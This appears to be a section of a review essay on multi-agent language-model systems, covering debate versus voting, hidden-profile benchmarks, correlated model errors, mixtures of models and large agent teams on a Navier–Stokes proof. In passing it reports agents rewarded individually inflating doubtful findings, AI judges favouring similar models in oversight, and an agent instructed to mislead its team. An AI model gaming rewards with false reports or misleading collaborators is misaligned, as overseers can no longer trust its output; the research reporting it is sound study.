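Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by taking a majority vote before the debate began. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent was right 72.1 per cent of the time on average, the vote 76.9 per cent, and the best of nine versions of debate 73.8 per cent. With Llama3.1-8B, one agent was right 62.0 per cent of the time, the vote 72.4 per cent, and the best debate 69.9 per cent. The vote was more accurate than debate with both models, and it took less computation because it used only the agents' first answers.

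Debate did slightly better than the vote on a few tests, such as the medical one, but much worse in arithmetic. There, the vote of the Qwen agents was right 99 per cent of the time. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, the group was right only 67 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent's belief is an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to decide what to say, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it reads. Suppose each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. In the next round it reads five answers, including its own, of which three on average are right. Its expected belief is then (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. Its actual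 belief can rise to 0.73 if all five answers are right, or fall to 0.4 if all are wrong. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate, because all five agents have read the same answers and tend to be wrong together. In this example, the vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 67.5 per cent after one round of reading, when the agents have written ten answers in total. A vote over nine independent answers would have used less compute and been right 73 per cent of the time.

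The proof assumes that an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, however good the argument for it. People who solve the card puzzle in groups don't behave like this, since one student can show the others why the 7 matters. So the theorem still allows debate to help, but only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. That seems not to have been true for these small models, because the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

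Choi and colleagues also tried changing the debate to favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 per cent, well above the vote. Part of the gain must come from giving agents that are still wrong several more attempts, and nobody can use this method in practice because it requires knowing the answer. A practical version, in which agents keep or adopt the majority's answer, reached about 76 per cent, slightly below the plain vote.

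Results in other comparisons also depend heavily on the baseline. *PACE* (2026) re-analyses an evaluation by Jwalapuram and colleagues and finds that groups beat a single answer in 42 per cent of comparisons, but beat a vote over independent answers in only 25 per cent. These figures are somewhat unfair to groups, because the evaluation reported the best score observed for each baseline.

Giving both sides the same limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela noticed that a single Gemini 2.5 agent usually stopped thinking well before its limit, while a group with the same total limit wrote more because it made several separate calls. When they asked the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question before answering, its accuracy often improved.

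### The equal-budget ladder

To address this problem, He and colleagues compare each group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens. A group reaches level 1 if it is right more often than one agent, level 2 if it also beats the independent agents' majority vote, and level 3 if it also beats their pass@n. Level 3 is the strict test of interaction. A group must pass a statistical test at each level before moving to the next.

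Pass@n is the upper limit for independent agents because a choice among their answers can't be right unless at least one of the answers is. A judge that reads the answers and then writes a new one can exceed this limit, but it is then part of an interacting group.

He and colleagues also prove that pass@n can't exceed n times the accuracy of one agent. If a lone agent is right 2 per cent of the time, ten of them will produce a right answer at most 20 per cent of the time, which leaves a group plenty of room to do better. If a lone agent is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, two agents reach 99 per cent. A group can therefore reach level 3 much more easily on tasks that its members nearly always fail alone.

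### When every agent has the same information

He and colleagues first tested groups whose members could all see the whole question. The six tests covered graduate-level science, long documents, scanned pages, web research, software repair and proofs in algebra. Agents with 9 billion parameters worked by debate, through a shared message board called DeLM, or under a coordinator called AOrchestra that handed out subtasks. None of the three methods reliably beat a vote among independent agents at equal cost on any test.

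In software repair, debate scored 17 percentage points below the vote, AOrchestra 36 and DeLM 51. But He and colleagues rebuilt these systems to fit their own software, and with DeLM and AOrchestra an agent's work didn't count if it hadn't recorded an answer by the end. The largest gaps may therefore reflect unfinished work as well as bad advice. The results for science questions don't have this problem. There, four agents with 27 billion parameters debated for two rounds and didn't reliably beat even one agent. They were right 89.9 per cent of the time, while pass@n at the same budget was 94.8 per cent.

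One arrangement did beat the vote on all four tests where He and colleagues tried it. The 9-billion-parameter agents used a message board, and then a 27-billion-parameter judge chose among their answers. This gained between 4 and 13 points over the vote. With a judge of the agents' own size, only one test showed a clear gain. A good judge can therefore recover right answers that the majority overlooks, but selecting among answers can't by itself take a group past pass@n.

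### When each agent has different facts

The results were quite different on HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions modelled on the hidden profiles that psychologists use with human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes the benchmark. In one problem, four agents must choose a safe place to go. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Only someone who puts these four facts together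 will see that people should go to North Hill by road.

Li, Naito and Shirado let groups discuss three such problems freely. People were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it. Those who had every fact from the start were right 60.4 per cent of the time. Agents running GPT-4.1 were right 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion and 23.3 per cent after it, compared with 73.3 per cent when they had every fact. Across all 65 problems and fifteen models, groups with split facts averaged 30.1 per cent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The agents could use a fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they rarely asked the others what facts they had.

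He and colleagues gave the same problems to groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents and varied what the agents could send. In one condition, called fact forwarding, a tool copied an agent's private facts word for word, and the software rejected anything else.

| What the agents exchanged | Right | Pass@n at the same budget | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 70.0% | 8.6 |
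| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 73.2% | 11.1 |
| All facts, with free comments | 88.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Facts only | 95.9% | 64.9% | 6.2 |

Pass@n is fairly high here because each problem has only three options, so at least one of several independent agents often picks the right one despite the misleading facts. Fact forwarding still beat pass@n by 31 points, and also beat it with models of 9 and 35 billion parameters. The longer debate passed the strict test too, so argument can work, but it was less accurate than forwarding and used almost twice as many tokens.

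Debate did worse because agents sent conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and other agents adopted them without learning the missing facts. In one case that He and colleagues describe, an argument attached to the facts persuaded even an agent that had every fact to choose the wrong option. Mercier and Sperber expect people who disagree to find the flaws in one another's arguments, but these agents seem to have been poor at it.

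A single agent with all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2 per cent of the time. The group was right 95.9 per cent of the time, a difference of about one problem in 65, so it did roughly as well as one fully informed mind. Sceptics about interaction predict this result, and it fits the proofs that dividing up evidence can't create information. Believers can answer that no member was fully informed at the start, and that the group had to find a way to inform one.

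### Did the test build in the need for a group?

HiddenBench can't show how often real work needs a group, because its problems were designed to need one. To get 57 of the 65 problems, Li, Naito and Shirado had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and kept those that agents solved at least 80 per cent of the time when given every fact and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only their own facts. If an experimenter hides a quarter of the evidence from each agent, we should expect the agents to do better when they share it. In many real cases the simplest remedy would be to give one agent all the evidence.

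The best reply is that some collections of evidence are too large for one agent to read, even if nobody hides anything. DocSweep, He and colleagues' set of questions about scattered documents, represents this situation. Agents following instructions that the same model had written for itself were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the group whose division of labour the researchers had designed. When the agents had to divide the reading among themselves as they went, they opened many of the same documents and were right only 20 per cent of the time, which beat the vote but didn't reliably beat pass@n. Having several readers therefore helped very little unless the reading was divided in advance.

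This reply is only partly convincing, because He and colleagues chose the limit of twelve actions themselves. The fair comparison for four agents with twelve actions each is one agent with 48, which they didn't test. Such an agent might well succeed, since each question had to be answerable by a reader who opened every relevant document. The case for a group is stronger when the limit comes from the model. Anchan and Sen report that Jwalapuram and colleagues raised GPT-5's score on a task with a very long context from 57.0 to 96.5 by dividing the task according to an expert's plan. Six automated systems for organising agents did badly on the same task. Elsewhere, they almost always lost to a vote that often cost less than a tenth as much.

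### Groups that organise themselves

He and colleagues also tested whether agents could organise themselves well without a designer. On HiddenBench, each of four identical agents could read only one message, but could give this allowance to another agent. An agent that received enough allowances could read everyone's facts and so become a hub.

Allowing transfers raised the accuracy of groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents from 49.6 to 67.7 per cent. In about a third of the runs, one agent became a hub. Once the hub had every fact, it answered about as well as a single agent that had started with them all, so these groups improved by gathering the facts in one agent.

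A self-organised group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents and scored below their pass@n. About two thirds of its tokens went on coordination, mostly on negotiating transfers and otherwise on waiting for the hub to finish. When the researchers appointed a hub in advance, the group was right 86.3 per cent of the time, used about half as many tokens and passed the strict test. The model could also write instructions for the same kind of hub before starting, from the rules alone. Groups that followed these instructions were right 87.9 per cent of the time and used less than half the tokens of a self-organised group.

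Only one of the six models formed hubs often. The larger gpt-oss-120b did so in 4.5 per cent of runs, and the other four never did. The rules also made hubs the obvious solution, because reading was scarce and agents could trade it. The experiment shows that identical agents can sometimes take on different roles without instructions, but it gives little reason to expect this of agents in general.

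### Groups trained on their own output

A group might also learn to cooperate from its own past work. He and colleagues had groups solve problems in which the facts were split among the agents. They kept the opening messages in which an agent stated every fact that only it knew, and trained the next generation of agents on those messages, without supplying the right answers. The second generation learned from the shortest of these messages from the first.

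With 9-billion-parameter agents, the original groups scored 25 points below the pass@n of untrained agents at the same budget. The first trained generation scored 3 points below that baseline, and the second scored 16 points above it. A control group given the same amount of training, but on messages from the untrained model, ended 3 points below the baseline, so learning from the improved generation mattered.

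The agents didn't become better at solving problems on their own. In a related run with longer debates, one agent with all the facts was right 92.7 per cent of the time before the first round of training and 92.6 per cent after it. But groups gained almost 18 points on problems that agents from before and after that training could solve alone. The agents had learned to tell one another what they knew, which is a real improvement in the group, though the training had selected for this behaviour.

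He and colleagues continued the training for more generations on three other tasks. On problems like those in HiddenBench, accuracy rose from 51 to 89 per cent over five generations, while a trained agent working alone stayed below 18 per cent because it still lacked the others' facts. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, the score rose from zero to 4.5 out of 25 over six generations. A control run that kept learning from the games of one fixed generation stopped at 2.9.

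The third task is more relevant to the dispute, because every agent could see the whole problem. The agents had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and over four generations the group's success rate rose from 61 to 95 per cent. But the first drafts that agents wrote alone also improved, from 37 to 67 per cent. He and colleagues didn't train single agents on their own plans for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement needed a group. Part of it may have come from shorter thinking, since the share of calls that ran out of tokens fell from 60 to 27 per cent. The gains on new problems also shrank with each generation, from 29.5 points to 8.0, 2.4 and then 2.1. He and colleagues think this happens because, as a group improves, it has fewer problems left that it can solve only sometimes.

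Training can also make a group worse if it rewards the wrong thing. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four small agents searched software manuals for passages that contradicted each other, and the group's report combined everything they claimed to have found. Before training, 33 per cent of the claims were correct. When training rewarded each agent for its own success, the agents reported a growing number of doubtful finds, and only 12 per cent of the claims were correct. Rewarding all the agents equally for the group's result gave 15 per cent. The researchers then used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to split the credit for a correct find among the agents that reported it, and penalised each agent for its own wrong claims. The share of correct claims rose to 58 per cent, although the group still found only 9 per cent of the contradictions.

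### Tasks that suit groups and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of group on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of group, the agents worked separately and the software simply joined their results. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. The table gives the average success rates on five of the tests.

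| Task | One agent | Group without communication | Best group with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

On the sixth test, a set of command-line tasks, the group without communication did about as well as one agent, and the group with a coordinator did worse. Across all tests and kinds of group, the average effect of using a group was close to zero (−0.3 per cent).

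Financial analysis suits a group because agents can study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, but in the planning test each step depends on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The group used up its limited number of steps on messages, though the job needed only three actions.

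Kim, Gu and colleagues report these changes as proportions of the single agent's score, so the gain in financial analysis is 81 per cent and the worst loss in planning is 70 per cent. Neither figure measures the effect of communication. In planning, the agents that did not communicate lost 70 per cent, while those that did lost between 39 and 50 per cent. In financial analysis, the agents gained about 20 of the 28 points without communicating. Communication seems to help in all five rows, but the last column shows the best of three arrangements, and the groups that did not communicate had no vote or judge to choose among their results. The study therefore doesn't show whether any group would have beaten a vote. The researchers matched the total number of steps but not tokens, and they estimate that the groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent.

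They also derive a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Planning and software repair fit this rule, but office tasks don't, since a single agent already managed 63 per cent and the best group still did slightly better. Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting success rates, explaining only 37 per cent of the variation.

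### Two million agents on Moltbook

All these groups had at most sixteen members, and someone had set them to work on the same problem. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, more than two million agents write posts and comment on one another's without anyone organising them in this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested whether such a population would solve problems together of its own accord. They used agents that looked like ordinary members to post 2,158 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, and waited for comments.

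No one commented on 98.4 per cent of the posts. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that commonly run these agents, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly when working alone.

Only 35 posts received comments, so there are very few cases for comparing joint and individual accuracy. At least one comment was right on four of the 35 questions, and the discussion as a whole was right on three. These cases are too few to show that discussion made the answers worse, but they give no sign that agents combined partial ideas into an answer that none of them had. The agents hardly tried to do so, since about three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting question.

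Easier tasks also went mostly unanswered. Li, Li and colleagues started 50 threads in which an agent only had to read the last number in a sequence and post the next one. Thirty-five threads got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, of which only six continued the count correctly. Discussions across the whole site rarely went beyond a single round of replies, so the low response wasn't peculiar to the experiment.

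When the agents replied, they could combine facts from different members. In 103 posts, the researchers asked a simple arithmetic question and put the numbers needed to answer it in comments by different agents. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply from anyone else. The other ten received twelve comments with attempted solutions, of which eleven were correct.

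## How different AI agents are from one another

More than two million agents use Moltbook, but many of them run on the same few models. A million copies of one model can certainly do more work than one copy. For solving hard problems, though, they count as a million minds only if some of them get right what the others get wrong. Agents can differ in four ways:

- By chance, because a language model picks each token partly at random.
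- In their roles and prompts, as when a developer tells one copy to act as a mathematician and another as a sceptical reviewer.
- In their histories, because copies that have read or done different things have different information.
- In the underlying model, because companies train their models on different data and by different methods.

### Copies that differ only by chance

Anchan and Sen use a simple model of how much chance differences can help. Suppose each copy fails with probability ε. A fraction ρ of the time, all the copies succeed or fail together, and otherwise they fail independently. The probability that all n copies fail is then

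ρε + (1 − ρ)εⁿ

With ε at 0.2 and ρ at 0.3, one copy fails 20 per cent of the time. The chance that every copy fails is about 6 per cent with ten copies, and still about 6 per cent with a million. Anchan and Sen compare this floor, ρε, with the error rate that a single agent still has after thinking for as long as thinking helps. If that rate is 10 per cent, running enough copies is a better use of the same computation, provided someone can recognise a right answer, but if it is 4 per cent, the single agent is better.

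Many requests have no right answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

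Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using metaphors that 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the newer models were about as repetitive as the earlier ones by this measure.

But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the original study that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that their typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The repetition is therefore real, but much smaller than it seems when the comparison is with answers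 to unrelated requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2.

Counting ideas shows the differences more clearly. Of the newer models' 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2 per cent in answers from 43 of the original models. The remaining metaphors were quite varied and included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, but most of the rarer ones came from five models that tended to offer several at once. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics.

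People might choose the river just as often, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

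### Roles, prompts and histories

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make copies differ. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt almost tripled a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings used. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, although the most common idea became less dominant. Much of the new variety may therefore have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

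Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, separated the effect of giving agents different roles from the effect of using different models, on questions with right answers. They used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), seven tests, and groups of 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated. The table gives their results for voting.

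| How the agents differed | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 16 | 65.5% |
| Roles | 8 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Roles and models | 2 | 76.9% |

Roles alone added half a point and different models added six, even though roles made the agents' texts more varied. Yang and colleagues estimate how many independent directions a group's embeddings cover, which is 1 if all the texts are alike. On one set of science questions, roles raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Different models raised the estimate only to about 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. So a group's texts can be more varied without the group making more useful attempts at a problem.

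It isn't clear why roles added five points to the mixed groups when they added almost nothing to groups of one model. Some of the results for roles also look like artefacts. In another test, on formal logic, identical gpt-5-mini agents were right at most 6 per cent of the time, while agents with different roles were right 35 to 55 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the identical agents probably failed to give their answers in the expected form.

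Hidden-profile tests by He and colleagues showed that giving agents different information has a much larger effect than giving them different roles. If a million copies each read a different document, together they have far more information than any one copy, even if they all reason alike.

These differences can fade as agents keep working. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares ways of storing what each agent has experienced. When the system repeatedly summarised the agents' memories, the population stopped becoming more varied at about 200 agents. This is handoff loss within a single agent, because a summary tends to drop the details that distinguish one history from another. A different memory design kept agents distinct in a population of 500. However, the experiment measured how varied the agents' behaviour was, and greater variety doesn't necessarily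 solve more problems.

### Different models, shared mistakes

Using models from different companies should reduce correlated errors, but by less than we might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, mostly with ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

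In the larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Agreement above the chance level doesn't always mean that two models think alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key can also be wrong. The questions came from MMLU, which has enough mistakes that other researchers have published a corrected version. If two models give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, they seem to share an error. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so a larger share of their apparent errors comes from faulty keys, which could explain part of the trend.

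Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right half the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 25 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 8 per cent, so they would agree on 33 per cent. If they instead agree on 60 per cent, κ is 0.4. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

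Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The similarity of their mistakes rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All these models were much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, but if the trend has continued, today's best models make fewer mistakes and have a larger share of them in common.

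One model is a poor check on another if they make the same mistakes. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

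Kim, Garg and colleagues use a simulated job market to illustrate the harm correlated errors can do. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms' rankings were independent, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none, as we would expect if there were only five or six independent firms. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a badly qualified applicant should do poorly everywhere.

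The differences that remain between models can be valuable. Goel and colleagues had small models label questions and then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the small models' mistakes, and they learned to answer some questions that they got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead.

### Mixtures against repeated samples of the best model

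Mixing models looked like a clear success in 2024. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged models in layers, and each model read all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. A mixture of open models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5 per cent.

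Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether a system that combines several answers needs different models. In each setup, the first layer produced six answers, and the same second-layer model used them to write the final answer. The system scored 59.1 when the six answers came from six different models and 65.7 when they all came from the best of the six. Alone, the best model scored 53.1 and the other five scored between 25 and 44. Combining answers therefore helped, but including the weaker models reduced the benefit.

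They then tried more than 70 combinations of models and settings on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Groups did better when their members' answers were more accurate and when those answers were more varied, but the effect of accuracy was 1.4 to 3.2 times as large.

Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that groups of identical agents stop improving at about four members, while mixed groups continue to improve up to about eight. To explain why, they treat useful differences as channels of evidence. If each independent channel reveals any missing piece of evidence with probability α, then after K channels the remaining uncertainty about the answer is at most

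(1 − α)ᴷ

of what it was at the start. With α at 0.3, at most 49 per cent remains after two channels and 6 per cent after eight. If sixteen identical agents mostly repeat one another, they may provide only two channels. The formula explains why adding such agents stops helping, but it assumes that the channels are independent and doesn't tell us how many a particular group has.

The studies probably disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Yang and colleagues compare mixed groups with the average of three groups, each built from a different model, while Li, Lin and colleagues compare them with the best model. In one of Li, Lin and colleagues' tests, six answers from a Llama model led to a score of 71.3, six from a Qwen model to 69.0, and three from each to 70.7. The mixture beat the average of the two single-model groups, 70.1, but lost to the Llama group. Yang and colleagues'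 six-point gain from mixing models could therefore be much smaller against the best of their three models.

The case for mixing models is stronger when each is best at something different. Li, Lin and colleagues combined their three tests into one and gave the group a specialist for each. The best mixture scored 60.0, compared with 59.7 for repeated answers from the best all-round model. But sending each question to the right specialist and taking six answers from it scored 62.7, so asking a single model can work better than mixing if someone knows which model suits the question. Otherwise, it may help to pick a team whose members fail on different questions. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams chosen partly for uncorrelated errors beat teams chosen only for quality under all four methods of combining their answers.

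### How well someone can pick the right answer

A mixed team often produces both better and worse answers than its best member would, so its value depends on telling them apart. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calculate how much skill this takes. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer, and μ the average quality of the strongest model alone. A selector with skill s gets an answer of average quality sO + (1 − s)M, so s is 0 for picking at random and 1 for always picking the best. The mixed team beats the strongest model if s exceeds

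(μ − M) / (O − M)

If M is 60, O is 80 and μ is 70, the selector needs a skill of at least 0.5. If weaker members lower M to 50 without changing O, the selector needs a skill of at least 0.67.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks, with AI judges comparing each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. The judges preferred the mixed team's answer 81 per cent of the time when a judge had picked it, 50 per cent when a vote had, and 18 per cent when a model had blended the team's answers into one. A team of Opus copies won 51 per cent of the time. The judging that chose the answers overlapped with the judging that scored them, and with fully independent judges the effects were 53 to 67 per cent smaller but in the same direction.

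The independent judges rated all 756 comparisons involving the Opus copies as ties. The formula likewise assumes that choosing among copies gains nothing. That may be reasonable for open-ended writing, but not for problems with a right answer, where the chance that at least one copy is correct (pass@n) can rise with every added copy.

The formula doesn't fully reconcile the earlier studies either. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that a blend of a team's answers will be about as good as the team's average answer, or worse. But in Li, Lin and colleagues' test, the six models averaged 37 alone, and the blend of their answers scored 59, higher than any single model's score, so the model that wrote the blend must have done more than average their answers.

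### Influence and competence

When agents discuss a problem, the result also depends on whom they believe. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) built groups from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi models. They measured each agent's competence separately and controlled how much influence it had over the others. The table shows how much discussion raised or lowered the groups' accuracy, in percentage points.

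| Group | School maths | Mixed subjects | Graduate science | Interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Different models | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Different ways of reasoning | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Both differences | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Most influence for competent agents | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Influence unrelated to competence | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
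| Most influence for less competent agents | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Diversity alone made little difference, but changing how influence was distributed among agents could turn a five-point gain into a five-point loss. Das and Roy traced this effect to how agents treated evidence. Agents usually accepted strong, correct evidence from anyone, but gave weak or wrong evidence more weight when it came from a high-status agent. Over several rounds, the group could lose a right answer that one member had started with.

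An experimenter who already knows which agents are competent could ask the best one. The gains in the table are improvements on the groups' own first answers, so they don't show that a group beat its most competent member.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of four different models with each team's best member. The models used included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and much weaker ones. Each team discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On five difficult tests, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member. Telling the team which agent had the most expertise on a problem didn't close the gap, whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

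The equal vote made this harder for the experts, since an expert who convinced nobody would normally be outvoted. But the transcripts also show that the agents tended to settle between the expert's view and everyone else's, and teams that compromised more did worse. Larger teams diluted the expert's knowledge further. A compromise doesn't help when the expert is right and the others are wrong, though it may be sensible when people guess a weight. Compromising did protect the teams against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to mislead the others, the team's results hardly suffered.

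## Large teams of AI agents in mathematics and science

Pappu and colleagues studied small teams of agents on questions that already had known answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic set hundreds or thousands of agents to work together on much bigger problems, including one in mathematics that had been open for about 90 years. The results matter far more than those of laboratory tests. But the companies mainly wanted results and didn't compare ways of organising agents, so we have to estimate from the circumstances how much the exchange between agents contributed.

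### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Mathematicians didn't know whether the equations could break down in what they call a singularity, where a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against this by smoothing out the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer, as it did for six other "Millennium Prize" problems.

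On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest. In the proof, a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. An AI model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found it. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They launched agents on all the open ones and on some easier problems, using an unreleased model still in training. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message other agents in their own group. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem,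 so that some tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and found a singularity that forms without any outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, which they passed on in new prompts. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents working at once.

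The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. That time includes the Euler run, so the work that built on the Euler solution lasted at most about 38 hours. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed about 41 years to write that many tokens. If the proof took that much work, one agent could not have produced it in the time available, which is the weakest reading of "qualitatively new".

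### What else could explain the proof

The procedure resembles that of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, which explored separately before sharing what they found. It may have worked for the same reason, but several other things also changed during the run.

The researchers switched the agents to a version of the model with more training partway through. OpenAI doesn't report what the agents had achieved before the switch, so the extra training might account for much of the progress. The agents also had the Euler solution to build on. It is hard to judge how much this helped, because the Navier–Stokes solution involves an outside force and the Euler solution doesn't. In any case, a lone agent could also have started from the Euler solution.

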